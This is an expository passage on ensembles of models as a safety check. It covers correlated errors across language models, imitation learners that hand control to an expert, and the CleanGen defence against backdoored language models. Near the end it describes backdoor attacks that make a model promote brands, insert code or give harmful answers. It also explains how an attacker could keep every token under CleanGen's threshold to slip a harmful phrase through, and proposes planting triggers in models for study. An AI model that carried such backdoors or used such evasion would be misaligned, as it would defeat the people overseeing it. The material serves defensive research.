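A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so five separate copies take up 70 gigabytes. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) note in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that keeping even one of the most effective models in memory is hard, and keeping five is impossible in many settings.

The table gives rough costs for k members, where 1 is the cost of a single network.

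| Construction | Training | Memory | Computation per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent seeds | k | k | k |
| Resampled data | k | k | k |
| Separate partitions | About 1, since each member sees 1/k of the data | k | k |
| Several output heads | Slightly over 1 | Slightly over 1 | Slightly over 1 |
| Low-rank adapters | One pretraining run, then k short ones | Slightly over 1 | Up to k |
| Training to disagree | More than k | k | k |

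*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compared a 16-member ensemble built with adapters to 16 separate networks. The adapter ensemble needed about 14 times fewer parameters, so it was only about 14 per cent larger than one network. When making predictions, it used 9 times less memory and was over 5 times faster. Training it took about as long as training the 16 networks one after another. The gain in speed is smaller than the reduction in size because each adapter changes the calculation inside the network, so the members cannot simply reuse one another's intermediate results.

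Building the set from adapters or output heads takes little compute because the members share most of their weights. A flaw in the shared weights affects every member, so a developer who saves compute this way loses some of the protection the set was meant to provide.

### How much agreement proves

If five models are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong at once with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But if 2 per cent of inputs contain something that misleads every model in the same way, such as sarcasm, all five will be wrong at least 2 per cent of the time, roughly 64,000 times as often. Adding more models of the same kind would not lower that 2 per cent minimum, as in Hubinger's argument about training methods.

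If each model still has an overall error rate of 5 per cent, the five will agree on about 86 per cent of inputs, and when they agree they will be wrong about 2.3 per cent of the time. The company pays for five models and asks the representative about one email in seven, but the error rate on the emails it handles automatically falls only from 5 to 2.3 per cent.

Each model is right 95 per cent of the time in both cases, so the developers cannot use ordinary accuracy figures to tell the two cases apart. They have to measure how often the models fail together.

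### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The usual reliability calculation assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

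Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of an extensively tested reference program.

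Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent. The difference was 100 standard deviations. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and a California program failed on all of them.

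About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For instance, some students who had to test whether three points lie on a line forgot one of the two possible arrangements. The specification was clear on this point, so they had made the same mistake in geometry. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made.

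The experiment covered one small task. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their hypothesis concerned one aspect of N-version programming, the statistical independence of failures. They did not conclude that the method is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 setups, each of which wrote a program. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 tests. In 429 of a million cases, two or more programs failed together, compared with 115 expected. Most of the failing programs shared one error: they drew a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same. The error appeared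 in all three languages and in programs from different tools.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, taken over all 17,296 possible groups. But 32 per cent of the groups still failed, about 416 times each on average, because voting removed the isolated mistakes but hardly reduced the shared one.

A system that acts only on unanimous outputs would have done better. Eighteen of the programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If all 18 shared the circle error, about 5 per cent of the groups would consist entirely of programs with that error. Every other group would contain at least one program without the error, which could trigger a query.

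### Errors that language models share

Companies train language models on much of the same public text, so their models have a lot in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. It uses existing records of 71 models on 14,042 questions from the HELM leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

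When the two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. On the Hugging Face questions, two models of average accuracy with different makers and designs still gave the same wrong answer to about 40 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a maker raised that figure by 7 percentage points, and sharing a design raised it by 8. More accurate models matched more often, even when they had different makers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9 per cent of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues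 knew of no public link between them. A developer who put both in a set could pay for a second model that adds almost no diversity.

Some wrong answers attract all models, so random guessing may be the wrong baseline for judging how often models make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are, and counts only the agreement beyond what that would predict. This helps identify models that resemble each other. But if a system acts on agreement, shared errors are just as dangerous when they come from a tempting wrong answer as when they come from the models' common ancestry.

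Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for a different problem. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of questions with four options would agree 81.3 per cent of the time if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, the score is (90 − 81.3)/(100 − 81.3), or 0.46. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

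Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The score rose with accuracy on both question sets. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, which was stronger for models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues did not establish a cause, and most people do not use these models to answer multiple-choice questions.

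Most results from 2026 show that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems to four models, and all four were wrong on 172 (5.7 per cent). In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all three members of an ensemble gave the same wrong answer to about 6 per cent of medical questions on average. The members of an ensemble of leading models did so on 9 per cent when they could consult retrieved documents.

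Numerical estimates are no more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, whereas those between human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3. Afrin and Shihab's formula for evaluators implies that averaging estimates with such strongly correlated errors improves accuracy little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of small models estimating unknown quantities, so 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty estimates from one model were typically worth 1.08. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key, which make every correct model look wrong in the same direction.

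Rare inputs matter most for safety, and shared errors seem to be worse there. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. On typical inputs, 66 per cent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest values allowed, 72 per cent did, and by a larger margin. A majority vote of five programs was fully correct 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for a single program. That gain was 44 per cent of what it would have been with independent errors, and the figure fell to 24 per cent when the same model wrote all five programs. Changing the instructions to the models made almost no difference.

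### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Most of these studies compare two models at a time, but a larger set fails only when every member does. How often each pair fails together does not determine how often all the members do. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions. The table shows two ways their errors might be spread across four equally common kinds of question.

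| Kind of question | Who is wrong in set 1 | Who is wrong in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody | All three |
| Second | A and B | A only |
| Third | A and C | B only |
| Fourth | B and C | C only |

In both sets, any two models are both wrong on exactly a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. But in set 1 all three models are never wrong on the same question, while in set 2 all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

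*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and measures joint failure directly. It tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems with open answers. All the models were wrong on the same 17 of the 330 problems (5.2 per cent), and the best single model was wrong on 16.4 per cent.

A common way to estimate how often models fail together assumes that each model's error depends on hidden, normally distributed factors that the models partly share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a method of this kind to choose the members of an ensemble. When Chen fitted a version of it to every pair among the 67 models, it predicted that all would fail on 2.3 per cent of the problems, less than half the observed figure. Chen attributes the gap to problems that make every model fail at once, like the sarcastic emails in the earlier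 example. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere between 3 and 8 per cent.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a set look safer than it is, because with dozens of models and four options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen asked the same questions without the options, every model got the same ten wrong.

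For a scheme that requires unanimity, these figures are upper limits, because if every model is wrong but they give different answers, the system queries and no harm follows. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A majority vote was wrong on nearly 16 per cent, but a system that acted only when all 15 agreed could have been wrong on at most 1.6 per cent. It would have had to query whenever any model, even the weakest, gave a different answer from the others.

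### Comparing answers from different language models

Choosing models from different companies may reduce shared errors a little, but it makes their outputs harder to compare. A language model's *tokeniser* splits text into tokens, and each model family splits it differently. One model may treat "discount" as a single token with a probability of 0.3. Another may write "dis" with a probability of 0.4 and then "count" with a probability of 0.75. Both give the word a probability of 0.3, but they would seem to disagree if we compared only their next tokens.

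Methods that combine models token by token therefore need a way to match the two vocabularies. Some look for the most similar spelling, some match a token to the beginning of another, and others learn the match from data. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how matching can fail in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*. When two models answered a question about the hormone epinephrine, the method matched one model's "rine" to the other's "r" with a space before it. The combined answer was "epineph rine", which counted as wrong.

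Adding models to an ensemble can lower its accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues matched tokens by spelling, the average score over six tests fell from 61.6 with two models to 59.1 with three. They raised the three-model score to 65.5 by giving less weight to tokens and models that departed from the average. This weighting is a sensible way to improve accuracy, but it would be dangerous in a model set with a fallback, because a lone honest model that rejects a harmful action also departs from the average. The weighting would reduce that model's influence when the system should ask for help.

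Comparing complete texts avoids most of the matching problem. Each model splits a proposed reply into its own tokens and multiplies their probabilities. The rules based on minimum probabilities and overlap can then use these products. This requires access to every model's probabilities, which a company that sells only finished answers may not provide. The products for long texts will also differ widely, for the reasons given in the discussion of consensus sampling.

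A program that compares the wording of finished answers would treat "I'm afraid we can't" and "No discount is available" as a disagreement, even though they mean the same thing, and would query the representative unnecessarily. Chen found that an early version of his grading program, which looked for the first letter of an answer, had misjudged models that wrote at length. It got Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. Designers can reduce such errors by making every model choose from a fixed list of actions, such as refuse, grant or forward. If the answers have to be free text, another language model can judge whether they match, but it may share the members' errors.

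Even a simple comparison function can introduce the same fault into several programs. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision, so that tiny rounding differences would not count as failures. Four programmers used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision, so all four programs failed in borderline cases.

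### Can anyone show that the set contains a safe model?

The guarantees described earlier assume that the set contains a true model or a certain number of safe ones. For neural networks, a weaker condition is often enough. On every input that matters, at least one member must flag the harmful action, though it can be a different member each time. In the Colombian study, no model answered more than 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, but nearly every question was answered correctly by at least one model.

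Testing can provide only limited support for this condition. If a set has no joint failures in n random tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that joint failures happen less than once in a million decisions, developers would need about three million tests without one, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Because of this kind of difficulty, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. They found the other arguments for independence too weak to justify it either.

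Random tests are even less informative about deceptive models, since the testers may not have thought of the trigger. Evidence about how the members were trained can be more useful. If five members were trained on separate partitions of the data and an attacker's document is in only one partition, the other four members have never seen it. This holds for any trigger the document might contain, provided no copy reached another partition and the members don't share a pretrained base. Partitioning doesn't protect against flaws caused by the training method itself.

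Developers could also test a set by planting a known flaw in its base model. They could train the base to reveal contracts whenever an email mentions a certain word, build adapters or further networks from it as usual, and count how many members still object to revealing them when the word appears. If none do, the set offers no protection against that type of flaw in the base. Some objections would be encouraging, but a natural flaw might persist where the planted one did not.

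Finally, the set could include a member too weak to carry out the harm in question, such as the small model that Kalai and colleagues suggest. But a weak member will also fail to propose many good outputs that the stronger members would, and the system will have to query or abstain each time.

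## Experiments with learners that hand over when models disagree

Tests of fixed inputs can show how often a set of networks errs together, but not what happens once the set starts to act. Robot researchers have measured this directly. They let a learner attempt a task, give it an expert to fall back on, and count both its failures and the expert's work. The expert, a person with a remote control or a program, is the reference policy. The basic experiment runs as follows:

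1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the researchers train one or more networks on the recordings.
2. The learner attempts the task. At every step, a rule called the *trigger* compares some measure of uncertainty with a threshold.
3. If the measure exceeds the threshold, the expert takes over until the rule returns control to the learner.
4. After each attempt, the researchers add the expert's actions to the training data and retrain the networks.
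5. At the end they test the learner alone and with the expert on call.

The measure of uncertainty may be disagreement within an ensemble or something that takes less compute, such as the confidence of a single network.

### The DAgger family

Most of these learners are based on DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method for stopping an imitator's errors from compounding. The learner acts, and the expert labels the states it reaches with the actions she would have taken there, so the learner gets examples from situations that its own mistakes created. But the expert has to label every state, and nothing stops the learner from crashing during training.

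SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, triggers the handover with a small second network instead of an ensemble. This network predicts whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The expert drives when the predicted answer is yes.

The tests took place in a car-racing simulator, on three tracks that the learner had not seen in training. The learner saw only a camera image, while the expert was a program that could read the exact state of the road. A learner trained only on recordings drove badly on its own. When the expert could take over, driving was perfect as measured by laps completed and damage per lap. The expert drove 7.1 per cent of the time on empty roads and 10.8 per cent in traffic. These shares fell as training continued, and after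 three more rounds Zhang and Cho rated the learner's own driving as perfect.

The trigger depends only on steering, so a learner that steered straight towards a stopped car without braking would count as safe if the expert would also have steered straight. The expert also took over instantly, which no human driver could do. A version that predicted the difference one second ahead showed a similar trend, but a driver may need more than a second to take over.

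Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced the second network with an ensemble. If the K members propose the actions a₁ to a_K, with mean ā, the learner may act only if

(1/K) × Σ (aₖ − ā)² ≤ χ  and  (ā − a_expert)² ≤ τ

where χ and τ are thresholds that the designers choose. The first condition limits the disagreement among the members, and the second limits the distance between their average and the expert's own action.

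Suppose four networks steer a car. On an open road they propose 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, and the variance is 0.00005. With an obstacle ahead, two propose −0.3 and two propose 0.3, to pass it on opposite sides. Their average is 0, which would drive the car into the obstacle, but the variance is 0.09, which is above a threshold χ of 0.001, so the expert takes over.

The rule assumes that experts stay well away from danger, so states unlike those in the demonstrations are probably the dangerous ones. Menda and colleagues tested it on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to stabilise using ten networks. The learner failed if the pendulum reached a state from which the expert could no longer stabilise it, much like an unrecoverable state in the Simplex architecture.

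They first compared the two conditions with thresholds set so that each let the learner act in the same share of all possible states. The variance condition permitted states close to those the expert had labelled. The condition that compared the learner's action with the expert's permitted haphazardly scattered states, some of them dangerous, because the two actions sometimes matched by luck. A learner that matches the expert by luck in an unfamiliar state may still act wrongly in the next one.

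With thresholds fixed in advance, the variance condition alone led to no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds, while the comparison with the expert led to some failures at both thresholds tested. Zero failures in 30 repetitions is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent per repetition. The variance condition also let the learner act in a much smaller region, so some of its advantage probably came from deferring to the expert more often. The paper does not report how often the expert acted.

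The full rule saves the expert no time, because she must supply an action at every step, either to be executed or to be compared with the learner's. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which deals with fast-moving systems and still uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, treats this as an advantage because an expert who is already acting needs no time to take over.

### Counting the expert's time

The number of actions an expert takes is a poor measure of her work. A supervisor who has to stop what she is doing, walk to a robot and find out what has gone wrong may spend longer on that than on the help itself. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, therefore measure her burden as

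L × C + D

where C is the number of switches between robot and supervisor in either direction, L is the time each switch takes and D is the number of actions she carries out, with one action as the unit of time. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, and two interventions of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

LazyDAgger uses SafeDAgger's trigger to call the supervisor but a stricter test to return control to the robot. While the supervisor is in control, her actions are known, so the system compares them directly with what the robot would have done. The robot takes over again only when the difference is below a threshold lower than the one for calling her. On three simulated walking and running tasks, this reduced the number of switches by 46 to 79 per cent.

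The researchers also tried both rules on a real robot arm that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The robot had learned from 20 demonstrations, and each method got ten trials.

| Method | Successes | Switches | Supervisor's actions | Robot's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0 of 10 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

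By the formula, LazyDAgger's rule burdened the supervisor less whenever a switch took more than 0.28 of an action. But she carried out 48 per cent of all actions under it, compared with 24 per cent under SafeDAgger's rule, so the robot was far from independent. Both of LazyDAgger's failures, and three of SafeDAgger's eight, happened because the trigger did not give her control even though the robot's action was far from hers. In SafeDAgger's other five failures, the trial ran out of actions because the rule kept returning control to the robot too early.

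*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) returned to the ensemble but did not rely on it alone, because familiar situations can also be dangerous. A robot that feeds a patient brings the spoon close to the mouth in every demonstration, so the ensemble's models may agree about the movement even though a small error would hurt the patient. ThriftyDAgger therefore adds a network that estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state, and calls the supervisor if disagreement is high or that chance is low.

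The system sets its thresholds from how often the supervisor is willing to take over, for example at 1 per cent of steps, so she doesn't have to choose them by hand. It sets each threshold at the level that 1 per cent of the states visited so far exceeded. This limits how often the robot hands over control, but not how long the supervisor keeps it. In one simulated task with the rate set at 1 per cent, she carried out about 42 per cent of the actions in successful training episodes.

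Ten volunteers also supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for LazyDAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger, and the volunteers found more matching cards. A robot still spent an average of 26 of the 350 steps idle, waiting for help. When volunteers watched all three robots without playing the game and decided for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks.

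### Whether disagreement beats simpler signals

The best direct evidence comes from two versions of ThriftyDAgger, one using only the ensemble and the other using only the estimated chance of success. The simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The table gives each robot's results after training. The last column covers only successful episodes, because Hoque and colleagues did not count actions in the others.

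| What calls the supervisor | Success alone | Success with help | Supervisor's share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger's second network | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 20% |
| The same, with LazyDAgger's test for handing back | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 12% |
| Estimated chance of success | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 2% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 8% |
| Either of the last two | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20% |
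| The supervisor's own judgement | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 14% |

Ensemble disagreement did about as well as SafeDAgger's trigger with less than half as many supervisor actions. But the robots had also trained under different rules, and the one with the ensemble was twice as capable at the start, so the trigger may explain only part of the difference. When the supervisor relied on her own judgement to decide when to take over, she performed 14 per cent of the actions, but that figure doesn't include the time she had to spend watching the robot, which was all the time it ran.

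SafeDAgger's rule did better here than LazyDAgger's, the reverse of the result with the cloth. With only 10 or 20 trials per method, chance could explain some of the reversal, but how the rules rank may also depend on the task.

Later studies compared a wider range of signals, though not ensembles. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a learner pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training.

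The agent could ask for help from a second agent that had trained on the test levels. The researchers tried five triggers based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as a low probability for its most likely action. They also tried an anomaly detector, which measures how much an input differs from the training data, on either the image or the agent's internal representation of it. They ran each trigger at many thresholds on 1,000 levels and compared the triggers at equal rates of asking for help.

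Every trigger did better than no help, even when the agent rarely asked. But all five uncertainty triggers did significantly worse than asking at random, and the better anomaly detector only matched random asking. The agent that asked when uncertain was confident when it made the mistake of passing the coin, and it mostly asked for help afterwards, at the far right wall.

Random asking spread the help over the whole level. For example, if an agent spends 20 steps near the coin and asks for help on a random tenth of all steps, it has an 88 per cent chance of asking at least once there. Random asking works in this case because the agent has many steps in which to correct its course. If a single wrong step caused the harm, the agent would take that step without asking nine times out of ten.

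To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two triggers on the test levels, which a real developer could not do. One received the game image and called the expert on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation. It called the expert less often when the coin was in view than when it was not, and mostly near ledges, where the expert's help with jumping was useful. The researchers suspect that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all, because in training the agent could win without locating it.

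If so, an ensemble might not help either. Networks trained on the same levels could all learn to run right, so they would agree even while jumping over the coin and never trigger a query. An ensemble whose members were trained to disagree on unlabelled test levels might do better, but the study did not include one.

In a much larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), the same group (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues) then tested 23 methods on 19 tasks: three mazes, eleven video games and five jobs for a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions. Each learner had mastered its training tasks and had access to the expert only in the changed test conditions. The score was the reward minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control, averaged over several penalty sizes.

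No method came first on more than three of the 19 tasks, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Triggers based on a single network's confidence beat the anomaly detector on ten tasks, although the detector had done better in CoinRun. A trigger trained with the expert in the test conditions did substantially better than every practical method on ten tasks, so current triggers miss much of the benefit the expert could provide.

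The researchers also found a way to choose a threshold without the expert. They trained a weakened copy of the learner on fewer tasks and used the original learner as its expert. Methods that set their thresholds this way came first on 14 of the 19 tasks. The researchers excluded tasks for which they could not build a suitable copy, so the method may work less well in general.

Neither study lists an ensemble among its triggers, and the published results for ensembles in the DAgger family do not include a comparison with random asking at the same rate. Ensemble disagreement has beaten a learned classifier and a direct comparison with the expert in a few simulated tasks, but these results do not show that it beats random asking under changed conditions.

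### Replacing suspicious tokens

A language model can hand over for a single token and then carry on. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, use this to protect against backdoors. Many developers build on models whose training data they cannot inspect, so they cannot rule out a planted trigger. CleanGen runs the suspect model together with a weaker *reference model*, and for each token calculates

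s = (probability under the suspect model) / (probability under the reference model)

If s is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. For example, if the suspect model gives a brand name a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.02, then s is 0.9/0.02 = 45, and CleanGen replaces the name. CP-k, the copyright filter, uses a similar test to reject a whole output when one model gives it a much higher probability than another does. CleanGen applies the test to each token and allows a factor of up to 20, or about 2^4.3.

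To save time, the suspect model writes four tokens before the reference model checks them all at once. If a token fails the check, the suspect model rewrites everything after it.

The researchers tested five backdoor attacks on models with about 7 billion parameters. The attacks made the models favour a brand, slant their opinions, insert a line of code or give harmful answers.

| Attack | Success without CleanGen | Success with CleanGen |
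|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions | 35% | 2% |
| Inserted code | 45% | 0% |
| Brand promotion | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, several turns | 65% | 2% |
| Harmful answers, single turn | 77% | 3% |

On ordinary prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5 per cent of the tokens. Scores on a standard test of helpfulness fell by at most 0.04 points out of 10, and each token took about 30 per cent longer on average. CleanGen replaced even fewer tokens with the inserted code, because the attacker's text was a single short line, so a low deferral rate does not show that the output is safe.

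The reference model does not have to be free of backdoors. Li and colleagues also used reference models that contained a backdoor from a different attack, and no attack succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time. They did not test two models with the same backdoor, and they name this as the main limitation. If both models strongly favour the harmful token, s stays near 1 and CleanGen keeps the token.

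All the attacks were older than the defence, so none was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew the threshold could choose a phrase whose words are all mildly plausible. Suppose a harmful phrase has ten tokens, and the suspect model gives each a probability of 0.9 while the reference model gives each 0.06. Then s is 15 for every token, and CleanGen accepts the whole phrase. When sampling, the suspect model would write the phrase about 35 per cent of the time, and the reference model less than once in a trillion attempts. A limit applied to the whole text would catch this, but it would have the problem of low overlap between long texts.

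### The results together

The next table puts the measured systems side by side. The fourth column counts the steps, actions or tokens that the fallback chose.

| System and task | Trigger | Fallback | Share deferred | Harm or failure avoided | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, simulated driving | Second network predicts a steering error | Driving program | 7% on empty roads, 11% in traffic | Poor driver alone, perfect with help | None reported |
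| EnsembleDAgger, pendulum | Variance among ten networks | Control program | Not reported | No failures in 30 repetitions | None reported; the learner also learned faster |
| LazyDAgger, folding cloth | Second network, with a stricter test for handing back | Person | 48% | Failures fell from 10 in 10 to 2 in 10 | None; the task took fewer actions |
| ThriftyDAgger, ring and cylinder | Ensemble variance or low chance of success | Person | 20% | Failures fell from 27 in 100 to 0 in 20 | None; robots in a fleet sometimes waited |
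| ThriftyDAgger, routing a real cable | The same | Person | 2% | Failures fell from 3 in 15 to 0 in 15 | None reported |
| CoinRun, moved coin | Uncertainty, anomaly or chance | Agent trained on the test levels | Varied from low to high | More coins reached, with random asking among the best | None; the study did not charge for help |
| CleanGen, backdoored language models | One model's probability at least 20 times the other's | Weaker language model | Under 5% on ordinary prompts | Attack success fell from 20–77% to 0–3% | At most 0.04 points of quality; 30% slower |

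The shares of actions handed over are not directly comparable. A person who handles 2 per cent of a robot's actions may have to stay beside it all day, while a second language model is always running anyway. Handing over did not reduce most of the robots' performance, because their expert was better at the task. A company whose learner outperforms its fallback would lose some performance at every handover, as CleanGen does when its weaker model picks a word.

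These systems deferred on a modest share of decisions, whereas the worst-case theory often allows queries at almost every step. But the tests were short, the researchers could restart every task, and no failure hurt anybody. Perfect records in 15 or 20 trials are also weak evidence about rare failures.

None of the systems in the table was tested with a deceptive member in a large model set that was still learning. The travel agency experiment had half a million models, all honest, and the image test of consensus sampling had one unsafe source among three and involved no training. CleanGen comes closest because its models were backdoored, but it used them only in pairs, neither model changed during the test, and each attack began as soon as its trigger phrase appeared.

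A direct test would be feasible with small networks. Researchers could train a hundred of them to imitate an expert, plant a different trigger in each of thirty, and then run the usual loop of acting, querying and retraining. If one query exposed many of the thirty at once, that would favour Cohen's view of how deceptive models behave. If each needed its own query, the number of queries would grow as in Christiano's example. Retraining complicates the test, because in the Bayesian theory a model that errs simply loses weight, whereas a network learns from the correction. It may drop the planted behaviour altogether or only in the situation where the expert caught it.
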